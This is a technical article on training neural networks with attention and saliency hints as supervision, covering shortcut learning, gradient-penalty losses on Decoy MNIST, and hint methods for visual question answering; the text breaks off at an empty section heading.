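# Attention Hints: Training Neural Networks with Saliency and Attention Maps as Supervision

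## What an attention hint is and how it becomes a loss

An attention hint is extra training information that marks which parts of an input should, or should not, matter for a neural network's answer. In ordinary supervised training, an example consists of an input and a label, such as a photograph and the word "cow", or a film review and the word "positive". A hint adds a third component, which may be a mask marking the cow's pixels, a highlight over the words that carry the reviewer's opinion, or a recording of where a person looked. The training procedure then penalises both wrong answers and disagreement between the hint and some measure of which parts of the input the answer depended on. Researchers call this explanation-guided learning, or explanation regularisation, because the measures come from methods that people first built to explain trained networks.

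### When several rules fit the data

Labels often leave open which rule a network should learn. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these images in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned to use location. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once the researchers moved the objects. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training images favours shape over location.

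Here, location is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model. Exposing it requires a shifted test, a test set in which correlations from the training data no longer hold (papers call it out-of-distribution). An ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same source as the training data, cannot expose it.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing algorithms automatically, defines shortcut learning more strictly. It splits the input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks; during deployment, it carries none. Shortcut learning means that the predictor relies on the spurious feature. This definition excludes the stars and moons, because shape alone determines the label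 there, and location, though equally predictive, adds no information. The broader definition covers both situations, and a hint can help most when the spurious feature is redundant, as location is here.

Both situations also occur outside toy images. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but fail on cows at the beach, and a pneumonia detector that learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The rule a network learns can even depend on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared language models from identical training pipelines that differed only in the random seed, and found that their reliance on particular shortcuts varied substantially, so the architecture alone did not determine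 the shortcut. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), which deliberately trains sets of models that agree on familiar data and disagree on shifted data, concludes that such cases need additional task-specific information, which a hint can supply.

### Measures of what an answer rests on

A hint is useful in training only if it can be compared with something in the network. Usually that is a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by how much it influences the output, or a set of attention weights.

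The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. For an output y and input values x₁, x₂, …, it consists of the derivatives

∂y/∂x₁, ∂y/∂x₂, …

and a large value at position i means that a small change to xᵢ would change the output a good deal. One backward pass through the network yields all of them. The weakness lies in the word "small". Take y = min(x, 1) at x = 5. The derivative is zero, because nudging x does nothing, yet setting x to 0 would bring y down from 1 to 0.

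Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first fifth of the path and 0 on the rest, so the score is 5 × 1/5 = 1, which is the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. The scores always add up to this difference, a property that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, calls completeness. Few people would want to compute these scores at every training step, because approximating the integral by a sum takes many gradient evaluations. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) relays the inventors' estimate that 20 to 300 evaluations bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

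Grad-CAM works on the internal feature maps of a convolutional network, the grids of numbers that each record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute it in two steps. They average the gradient of the class score y over all Z positions of a feature map Aₖ, which gives the map a weight, and then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

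αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Grad-CAM discards the negative values in its map because those positions probably belong to other classes. The map has the same resolution as the feature maps, 14 × 14 for the last convolutional layer of VGG and AlexNet, so it can locate a cat but not its whiskers.

Attention weights are part of the network's own computation. An attention layer mixes information from different positions (words, or patches of an image) in shares that sum to one. It computes a score sᵢ for each position and turns the scores into shares:

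aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection in several languages, a word's score is the dot product of its internal vector and that of a summary token. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have many attention heads in each layer, each with its own weights, so using a hint requires first choosing which heads to compare it with. A position's share of the weight also does not exactly measure its influence, because a position may receive 60% of the weight and contribute a vector of zeros.

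### The general objective

Nearly all the methods fit one formula, which Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, write in essentially this form:

total loss = task loss + λ × hint loss

The training loss is the task loss plus the hint loss multiplied by λ, which sets how much the hint loss counts. The task loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and the hint loss measures how far its saliency map or attention weights are from the hint. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to lower this sum. The trained network runs on new inputs without hints.

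The usual way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. If those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this method favours a network that uses the shortcut. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) instead recommends raising λ until the label loss and the hint loss have about the same magnitude, which in most of its experiments meant λ = 1,000. Values ten times larger or smaller did little harm, but with a far larger value the hint loss outweighed the label loss so heavily that the model guessed at random. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to match a teacher's attention weights. Its best average score was 34.02, at λ = 0.5, and the score fell to 32.85 at λ = 1 and 31.82 at λ = 2. The λ values in the two papers can't be compared because their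 hint losses are in different units.

### A loss on attention weights

Suppose a sentence has four words, a person has marked the first two, and the network's attention weights are a = (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1). Dividing the marks by their number gives a normalised hint, h = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which sums to one just as the attention weights do. The usual hint loss is the cross-entropy between them (with natural logarithms):

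−Σ hᵢ log aᵢ = −0.5 log 0.1 − 0.5 log 0.2 = 1.15 + 0.80 ≈ 1.96

The loss is smallest when a equals h, where it is log 2 ≈ 0.69 rather than zero because the hint spreads its weight over two words. The disagreement between a and h is the amount by which the loss exceeds this minimum, here about 1.26.

Training lowers the third word's weight even though that word doesn't appear in the sum, because the weights must add up to one and the first two words can gain only what the others lose. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score sᵢ is aᵢ − hᵢ, which here gives (−0.4, −0.3, 0.6, 0.1). A step of gradient descent therefore raises the scores of the marked words and lowers the other two, with the third word's score falling the most.

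*X-MuTeST* leaves the marks as zeros and ones, which doubles the loss in this example and gives more weight to sentences with many marked words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), also on hate speech, lists three alternatives: the mean squared difference between a and h, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard distance between distributions) in either direction. The divergence from the hint to the attention weights differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant, so it trains the network identically. The reverse divergence is infinite if the hint is zero anywhere the attention is not, so an implementation has to replace the zeros with small positive numbers. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* averages over the heads of a layer, and did better with the final layer alone than with the last two or three.

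### A loss on gradients

With gradients, the common construction penalises sensitivity in the wrong places. Ross and colleagues write a mask A that equals 1 at each input value that should not matter and 0 elsewhere, and add to the task loss, for each example,

λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. In words: take the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities, keep the part outside the hint, square it and add it up. They sum over all classes because this proved slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone. An example without a hint has a mask of zeros and adds nothing, so a dataset may contain hints for only a few of its examples.

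This loss has an ancestor from 25 years earlier, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992). Drucker and Le Cun wanted small changes in an input to leave the output unchanged, so they penalized the network's derivatives with respect to its inputs. In its classical form, the penalty is the squared length of the gradient of the task loss with respect to the whole input. They reported significant improvements with several architectures and test sets. The penalty contained no hint, because it applied equally to every input value. Ross and colleagues' penalty is nearly the same when the mask is 1 everywhere, and their contribution was to let the mask vary within an input and between examples.

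The computational difficulty is that the program must differentiate twice, which is why the method is called "double backpropagation." Training requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, but this loss already contains a derivative with respect to the input. In a network with one hidden unit, y = v × max(0, ux), with u and x positive, the input gradient is uv and the penalty is (uv)². To find how u should change, the program differentiates the penalty with respect to u and gets 2uv². Nobody writes out such expressions for a deep network. Instead, the program runs forward through the layers, backward to get the input gradient, and then backward again through both of those passes.

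*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) counts the large linear operations (matrix products or convolutions) in a training step. A network with L layers normally needs 2L − 1. The 1992 penalty raises this to only 4L − 1, because it can reuse the gradient of the task loss. A penalty on some other quantity, such as summed log-probabilities, generally raises it to 5L − 2. For 50 layers, the counts are 99, 199 and 248, so a step with a penalty takes about two to two and a half times as much computation. Etmann also examined a problem in networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs either zero or its input. The input gradient, and therefore the penalty, jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but averaging over a batch of examples smooths the jumps enough for training to work.

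A careless implementation takes far more computation, since it may run 64 extra backward passes to get separate Grad-CAM maps for a batch of 64 images. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds up the images' class scores and runs one extra pass. The maps stay separate because each image's score depends only on that image. Batch normalisation in training mode breaks this, since it mixes statistics across the batch. Attention weights avoid the problem because the network computes them in the forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation is enough.

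### When a hint helps, and when it adds little

A model with two inputs can show what such a penalty does. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The weights then fit the data perfectly exactly when w₁ + w₂ = 1, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all work. Gradient descent from zero updates both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5).

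In a shifted test, x₁ and x₂ vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) then have a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Training with a hint that x₂ should not matter removes this error. The input gradient with respect to x₂ is w₂, so the hint loss is w₂², and only the weights (1, 0) bring both the task loss and the hint loss to zero. Any positive λ gives this solution, because the same weights minimize both losses.

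If x₁ and x₂ already vary independently in training, the task loss alone has its minimum at (1, 0). The hint loss is zero at that point, so adding it does not move the minimum. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise found that hints brought no noteworthy improvement to image classifiers on a version of their data without a shortcut.

Most real data lie in between. If the two inputs have correlation ρ and the labels contain noise of variance σ², the estimate of w₂ from n examples has a variance of about σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)). At ρ = 0.99 that is about 50 times the variance at ρ = 0. Enough data can still determine w₂, but reaching the same precision takes about 50 times as many examples, and a correct hint can replace the extra ones. A hint should therefore help most when a shortcut almost always agrees with the real feature, or when examples are few.

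A hint can also be wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, and someone marks x₂ as irrelevant. If x₁ and x₂ are identical in training, the hint still leads to the weights (1, 0), and the error on the shifted test is 0.18, compared with 0.08 without the hint.

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this trade. It treats the hint as a constraint that shrinks the set of models that training can choose from. The main parts of its error bound are the lowest error that any model in the smaller set can reach and a complexity term, which measures how easily models in the set could fit random labels. A good hint lowers the complexity term, but a bad one excludes the good models and so raises the lowest reachable error. For a linear model with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, a hint that keeps the weights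 within 30 degrees of a reference direction roughly halves the complexity term. That term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled examples, so with the hint, about a quarter of the labels would give the same complexity term. The examples that carry the hints need no labels. The theorem explains why a hint can reduce the number of labels needed, but it assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data, so the benefit under a shift, as in the two-input model, needs a separate argument.

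### Suppressing, rewarding and cutting out

One kind of hint loss on saliency maps suppresses saliency outside the hint and leaves saliency inside it unconstrained. Ross and colleagues use this kind. They considered making gradients large in the relevant places instead, but decided against it because even relevant inputs should have small gradients far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

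Hundal and colleagues object that pure suppression ignores how much saliency falls inside the hint. If the map is a raw gradient, training can satisfy the loss by making the network less sensitive to everything. Their loss is the average saliency outside the hint minus the average inside, so it penalises saliency outside and rewards it inside. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a system for answering questions about images, uses separate terms for the penalty and the reward. The first term rescales the map to a fixed length and penalises the saliency outside the hint. The second rewards the cosine similarity between map and hint, which is highest when the two are proportional.

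To see how the losses differ, we can apply each one to the four-part example above, with the first two parts marked. The middle column is for a map that stays inside the hint but puts all its weight on one of the two marked parts.

| Hint loss | Map (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) | Map (1, 0, 0, 0) | Map (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total saliency outside the hint | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Average outside minus average inside | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
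| One minus cosine similarity | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Mean squared difference | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.96 | infinite | 0.69 |

The top two losses let the network use any marked part, which is sensible when a mask covers a whole animal but its head would be enough. The other three require saliency on every marked part. Cross-entropy is the strictest. If a person highlights more words than the decision needs, it forces the network to spread its attention over all of them.

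Sufficiency training uses the same hint but needs no saliency map. It copies each input, removes everything outside the hint from the copy, keeps the label, and trains the network on both the copy and the original. In the two-input model the copy is (x₁, 0). Fitting the copies requires w₁ = 1 and fitting the full examples requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 0. This is the same answer the gradient penalty gives, but it takes no second derivative. Dembinsky and colleagues fill the removed parts with the average background colour. Ying and colleagues, whose model receives each image as a list of object vectors, overwrite the vectors outside the hint with −1.

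The method can remove only what lies outside the hint, so a colour tint over the whole picture remains in the cut-out image. It may also fail with a flexible network, which, unlike a linear model, could learn one rule for cut-out images and keep the shortcut for complete ones.

### Whether the map or the network has changed

A falling hint loss shows that the map has moved towards the hint, but it doesn't show whether the network now decides differently. Plausibility is how well a saliency map agrees with what people marked as important. Dembinsky and colleagues measure it mainly as the share of saliency inside the hint, which is 0.3 for the first map in the table. Ying and colleagues use the rank correlation between the map's scores and the human scores. Faithfulness, called fidelity in some papers, is how well the map reflects what the output depends on. Researchers measure it by changing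 the input and observing the output. Ying and colleagues remove the 10%, 25% or 50% of the input with the highest saliency and measure how far the network's confidence in its original answer falls. They also measure confidence when only those parts are kept. If the map is faithful, confidence falls a lot in the removal test and only a little when those parts are kept.

Training on a map can make the map plausible without making it faithful. Suppose a network outputs y = min(x, 1), where x is the brightness of a patch outside the hint. At x = 5 the gradient is zero, so the gradient loss is zero too, even though the output still depends entirely on whether the patch is there. A loss on attention weights has a similar problem, because the network can lower a position's weight and enlarge the vector it multiplies.

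Two checks do not rely on the map. The first is the shifted test, in which the shortcut stops working, so a network that still relies on it will do badly. Its result needs to be compared with that of the ordinary test, where the shortcut still works and a network that no longer uses it may well lose some accuracy. The second is the random-hint control, which repeats the training with random hints. If accuracy rises just as much, the content of the real hints was not the cause. This could well happen, because a random mask still penalises a good part of the input gradient, and Drucker and Le Cun had improved their networks by penalising all of it, without any hints.

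## Digits with a misleading patch: penalising input gradients

Researchers have run both of these checks on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Ross and colleagues made it to test their gradient penalty, and much of the later work on hint losses builds on their 2017 paper. The paper's experiments are small and all use one network, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units and a softmax output, which turns scores into class probabilities.

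### The three terms of the loss

The complete loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

where n runs over the training examples, k over the classes, i over the input values and j over the network's weights θ. Ross and colleagues label the terms "right answers", "right reasons" and "regular". In the first, yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so each example contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class: 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 at 0.1. The second is the gradient penalty from the previous section, with λ₁ for λ, and Aₙᵢ is 1 wherever input value i of example n should not matter. The third is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Its strength λ₂ was 0.0001 in every experiment, and later work has given it more importance than the paper did.

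A model with one input x and two classes shows why the penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging them on relevant ones. Let the probability of class 1 be p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Its gradient is wp(1 − p), which is 0.25w at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, but only 0.0099w when the model is 99% sure. For a given w, a loss that rewarded large gradients on relevant inputs would therefore push the model towards unsure answers. An irrelevant input should have a gradient of zero however confident the model is.

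The same model may explain why the second term uses logarithms. A penalty on the gradient of p would almost vanish on confident examples, and a network with a perfect shortcut is confident nearly everywhere. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is w(1 − 2p), whose size is still 0.98w at 99% confidence. Ross and colleagues report only that log-probabilities worked best in practice, but in their conference slides they interpret the summed log-probabilities as the prediction's distance from total uncertainty, so the term is large when an irrelevant input changes the network's confidence.

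Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked inputs because people's masks may be imprecise, and the penalty still lets the network use a marked input if that input helps a lot in predicting the labels. They also wanted a separate mask for each example, since the same input may matter in one image but not in another.

### Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer

MNIST consists of 28 × 28 pixel images of the digits 0 to 9. On the unmodified images, the network reached 98% accuracy on the training set and 96% on the test set. Decoy MNIST adds a 4 × 4 grey patch in a random corner of each image. In the training set, the patch's brightness is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 has a white patch (255) and a 9 has a nearly black one (30). In the test set, the brightness is random. The hint marks the patch, 16 of the 784 pixels, as irrelevant.

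Without hints, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% at test. A network that used only the patch would be right about 10% of the time at test, so this one had also learned something about the strokes. With hints, test accuracy returned to the ordinary 96%.

Iris-Cancer repeats the experiment with a table of numbers. Ross and colleagues took 50 flowers from each of two species and paired them with 50 breast tumours from each of two classes, always matching the same species to the same class. Each of the 100 rows has 4 flower measurements and 30 tumour measurements. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, the network averaged 92% accuracy, which fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows. When they trained the network with those four columns marked as irrelevant, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

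This dataset also provided a check on the saliency map. LIME, a popular explanation method, changes an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. It found only one important feature, a tumour measurement, although the 11-point drop shows that the flowers mattered. Input gradients picked out the flower measurements, and they are also far faster to compute. On Decoy MNIST, one explanation took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with gradients. At those speeds, each pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about 26 hours with LIME and 3 seconds with gradients.

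### Whether the hint did the work

The 2017 paper did not include random hints as a control, but *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) did. On Decoy MNIST, correct masks raised test accuracy by 19.9 points and arbitrary masks by 3.3. On a version with pictures of clothing, the gains were 31.1 and 1.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the content of the hints. The penalty also worked on a network that had already learned the shortcut. When the researchers switched it on after 50 rounds of training, accuracy dropped and then recovered.

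Friedrich and colleagues also tried a method that rewards saliency inside the hint. On the clothing images it scored 58.2%, no better than the 58.3% without hints, while Ross and colleagues' penalty reached 89.4%. This fits the decision to shrink gradients, but the evidence is mixed, because the rewarding method gained 21 points on the same images when its hints were incomplete.

Friedrich and colleagues scored how much saliency fell on the patch in Decoy MNIST. Training with the penalty reduced the score from 23.1% to zero for input gradients, which the loss penalised directly, but only from 38.7% to 13.3% for Grad-CAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. Yet test accuracy was 98.8%, the same as for a network that had never seen a patch. Relying on a random patch would have lowered accuracy, so the remaining saliency probably comes from the imprecision of Grad-CAM and LIME.

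A more serious doubt is how much of the improvement came from weight decay. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, varied the share of Decoy MNIST images that had masks. With the 2017 penalty, this made no difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they moved the weight decay away from its tuned value. They suspect that in much earlier work weight decay did most to remove the shortcut, or was at least indispensable. It may have been indispensable in the 2017 experiments, but it can't have been enough by itself, because the network without hints had the same weight decay and scored 55%.

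*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) explains how a network might still use the patch despite the penalty. The penalty controls the gradient only at the training examples, and Decoy MNIST's training patches have just ten brightness levels (255, 230, 205 and so on down to 30). If the network's output is flat at each of these levels and steps up or down between them, the gradient is zero at every training example, but the network can still tell the digit from the patch. Steep steps need large weights, which weight decay discourages. Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for a simpler class of models, in which the penalty removes a shortcut everywhere only if the fitted function is very smooth.

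Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient found when the marked pixels vary within a range around each example. This also catches functions that are flat at the example but change sharply nearby. Their best variant, which computes a guaranteed upper bound on that gradient, reached 97.0% on Decoy MNIST without weight decay. In the same comparison, the 2017 penalty reached 92.2% and training without hints reached 63.9%.

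### A task with two valid rules

Decoy MNIST has one correct rule and one misleading rule. Ross and colleagues also built a task in which two rules work equally well, to test whether a hint could make a network use one rather than the other. The images have 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. Neither is true in class 2.

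Without hints, the network's largest gradients lay in the corners in every run, which suggests that it had learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the large gradients moved to the top row. The change was gradual, and the network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of λ₁ values and numbers of marked examples.

The model needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, to switch rules. When every training batch included marked examples, 50 were enough. This is probably because, with 50 marked examples among roughly 20,000, a random batch of 256 contains 0.64 of them on average, so about half of all batches contain none and train the model on the labels alone. A single marked example could be enough for a linear model because, as Pukdee and colleagues note, its gradient is the same at every point.

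The evidence here is weaker than for the digits. Both rules give the right answer on every test image, so accuracy cannot show which one the network uses, and the researchers had to rely on gradients that the loss itself had changed. Testing on images that satisfy only one of the rules would have shown which rule it uses.

### How many examples a hint can replace

Ross and colleagues used the same task to measure how hints affect the amount of data needed. They trained on datasets of increasing size with four different hints, and adjusted λ₁ for each size.

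| Pixels marked as irrelevant | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 95% accuracy with almost 10,000 examples |
| All except the corners | 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples |
| All except the top-middle three | Better than no hint at equal data |
| The top-middle three | Better than no hint at equal data |
| The corners | Worse than no hint until the dataset is large enough |

With the best hint, the network needed about 99% fewer examples, but few real tasks allow a hint that strong. It nearly reveals the rule, because it leaves only 4 of the 25 pixels to consider and the network only has to learn that their colours must match.

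The last hint in the table is correct, since the corners are unnecessary and the top-middle rule is perfectly accurate. It still made learning worse, perhaps because the remaining rule is harder. Four corners can match in 4 ways, one for each colour, while three pixels can all differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. A correct hint can therefore reduce accuracy when data are scarce, if it excludes the easier of two valid rules.

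### Setting λ when the validation data share the shortcut

On held-out Decoy MNIST images with patches assigned as in training, a network that uses the patch would score close to 99.6%, and one that ignores it about 96%. Choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy would therefore give λ₁ = 0, which has the worst test accuracy.

Ross and colleagues' rule is to match the first two terms of the loss, which can be done without any shortcut-free data. They reason that a hint loss of this size pushes training away from solutions that fit the labels but violate the hint. They support the rule with a plot in which test accuracy peaks where the two terms are similar at the start of training. They could draw this plot because they had built the shifted test themselves. Heo and colleagues instead tuned on validation images whose decoys no longer matched the label, but someone who has such images could also train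 on them.

### Finding another explanation without hints

Sometimes nobody knows which inputs are misleading. For this case Ross and colleagues propose a procedure they call "find-another-explanation", which builds its own masks:

1. Train a network without hints.
2. Compute its input gradients on the whole training set, and mark every input value whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one. This usually marks 2–5% of the values.
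3. Train a new network with these marks as the mask A, so that it has to use something else.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

The procedure produces a series of networks that are accurate for different reasons, and a person who knows the subject chooses among them. On the colour task, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the ordinary test accuracy, but by the last repetition the networks had partly gone back to using the patch. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks were less accurate on the training data but more accurate on the test data. Someone with only the training data would see only the decline, so the final choice cannot be left to the procedure.

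It can also miss a valid rule. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, a master's thesis, gives a simple example: points in a plane, with one class where both coordinates are positive and the other where both are negative. Either coordinate is enough to separate them. The first network, however, tends to learn a diagonal boundary that depends on both, so the mask immediately covers everything and leaves the second network nothing to use. Ross instead trains two networks at once and penalises the squared cosine similarity between their gradients v and w,

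(v · w)² / ((v · v)(w · w))

which is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. The two networks then learned one horizontal and one vertical boundary.

### Why this case is easy

The patch in Decoy MNIST is small and separate from the digit. Heo and colleagues made a harder version in which the decoy fills half the image and changes sides at random. Ordinary training reached 15.1% test accuracy. The 2017 penalty raised this to 72.5%, though accuracy on the worst digit was only 46.2%. The penalty reached 96.9% only when combined with training on altered decoys. On its own, it had reduced the network's sensitivity to the decoy, and apparently to the digit as well.

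A mask cannot isolate a shortcut that lies on the same pixels as the digit, such as the colour of its strokes. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) tested the penalty on coloured digits, where each digit's colour gives away the label in training and the colours are inverted at test. Networks trained with the penalty scored 99.0% on Decoy MNIST but 0.2% on the coloured digits, where ordinary training also scored 0.2%.

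The masks are also exact, because the program that draws the patch also sets its position. Masks that are too small do little harm. In Friedrich and colleagues' control, masks over only part of the patch gained 19.6 points, almost as much as complete ones. Masks that are too large do more harm, because they also suppress pixels that the network needs. When Ghitu and colleagues damaged the masks for their own method in four ways, enlarging them hurt most.

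Above all, Ross and colleagues knew what the shortcut was because they had added it themselves. With the previous section's pneumonia detector, people first had to discover that the network was recognising hospitals. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that a network prevented from using one shortcut may rely more heavily on another that nobody has marked.

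## Questions about images: does the content of the hint matter?

On Decoy MNIST, the hint covered the shortcut. In visual question answering, the hint marks part of an image, but the best-known shortcut is in the wording of the question. This makes it harder to tell why a hint loss helps. In 2020, a control experiment with random hints showed that the gains of two prominent methods came from something other than the hints.

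### The task and the VQA-CP test

A visual question answering system receives an image and a question, such as "What is the man eating?", and picks an answer from a fixed list, usually of a thousand or more. Most of the experiments below use UpDn (short for "bottom-up top-down"), a network that works on objects instead of pixels. A separate detector finds the objects, typically 36 per image, and describes each with a vector of 2,048 numbers. UpDn turns the question into a vector, uses it to compute an attention weight for each object, and takes the weighted sum of the object vectors. It then combines this sum with the question vector to score each candidate answer between 0 and 1. A saliency map for UpDn therefore has one value per object.

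Such a network can often do well without using the image. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) describes training data in which "tennis" is the answer to about 40% of the questions that begin with "what sport". The wording is also easier to learn from than the image. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) points out that the word "banana" is always the same token, while bananas look different in every picture.

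*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced a test for this shortcut called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", where the common answers differ between training and test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues grouped the questions of an existing dataset by opening words and answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" fall into one group if both answers are "white". They then put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set. In the first version, the most frequent answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" at test. The kinds of images are the same in both sets. Most later work uses the second version, VQA-CP v2, which has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

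A rule that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scored 32.1% on the ordinary split and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2, where it still got a few points because annotators sometimes disagree about an answer. The network that won the 2016 challenge on this task scored 59.7% on the ordinary split, but 36.3% when Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested it on VQA-CP v2.

### HINT: ranking objects as people do

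HINT, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, takes its hints from VQA-HAT, a dataset for which people sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question. The recordings cover about 6% of the questions. To turn one into a hint, HINT gives each object the score

s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in and E_out are the average values of the human map inside and outside the object's box. An object with averages of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.75.

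The network's own score for object r is the gradient of the correct answer's score o, summed over the numbers in the object's vector P:

αᵣ = Σᵢ ∂o/∂Pᵣᵢ

The human scores lie between 0 and 1, but α can take any value, so HINT compares only the rankings:

total loss = Σ |αᵣ − αᵣ′| + λ × task loss

The sum runs over the pairs of objects that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. Suppose people score three objects 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the network's values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the first two objects are in the wrong order, so the hint loss is 0.3. (Here λ multiplies the task loss, and Selvaraju and colleagues set it to 10.)

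HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.5% to 46.7%, and on the ordinary split from 62.9% to 63.4%. Human maps for just 1.5% of the dataset raised accuracy by about 5 points. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to the attention weights, accuracy stayed at 39.4%. They attribute this to the layers after the attention, which don't have to use its output. To check, they hid objects one at a time and recorded how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with gradients and only 0.10 with attention weights.

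### SCR: penalising wrong answers too

Wu and Mooney noticed that a network can rely on the right object and still give the wrong answer. When the question was what a man is eating, UpDn relied on the banana but answered "hot dog", which is far more common in the training data. Their method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), adds two penalties that both use S(a, v), the summed gradient of answer a's probability with respect to the vector of object v.

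SCR starts from a set I of six objects that probably includes the important one. With a* as the correct answer, the "influence-strengthening" penalty is

min over v in I of Σ max(S(a*, u) − S(a*, v), 0)

where the sum runs over all objects u outside the set. The penalty is zero as soon as one object in the set has at least as much influence on the correct answer as every object outside it. This is more lenient than HINT, which asks for the complete human ranking.

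The "self-critical" penalty takes the object v* that gave this minimum, and up to five wrong answers that the network prefers to the correct one:

Σ w(a) × (S(a, v*) − S(a*, v*))

Lowering the loss reduces the banana's influence on the answer "hot dog" compared with its influence on the answer "banana". The weight w(a) is small for wrong answers that mean nearly the same as the right one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

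SCR scored 49.5% on VQA-CP v2 when the object sets came from people's written explanations of their answers, and 49.2% when they came from VQA-HAT. A version that used the nouns in the question and answer to choose objects reached 48.5%. Its sets contained only 54–57% of the objects in the human-derived sets, so a large change in the hints lowered accuracy by about one point. Wu and Mooney's breakdown by answer type shows that the gain was much larger on yes/no questions. With written explanations, accuracy on these rose from 42.7% to 72.4%, but accuracy on open questions (labeled "other" in the dataset because the answer is neither yes/no nor a number) rose only from 46.1% to 48.0%.

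### The random-hint control

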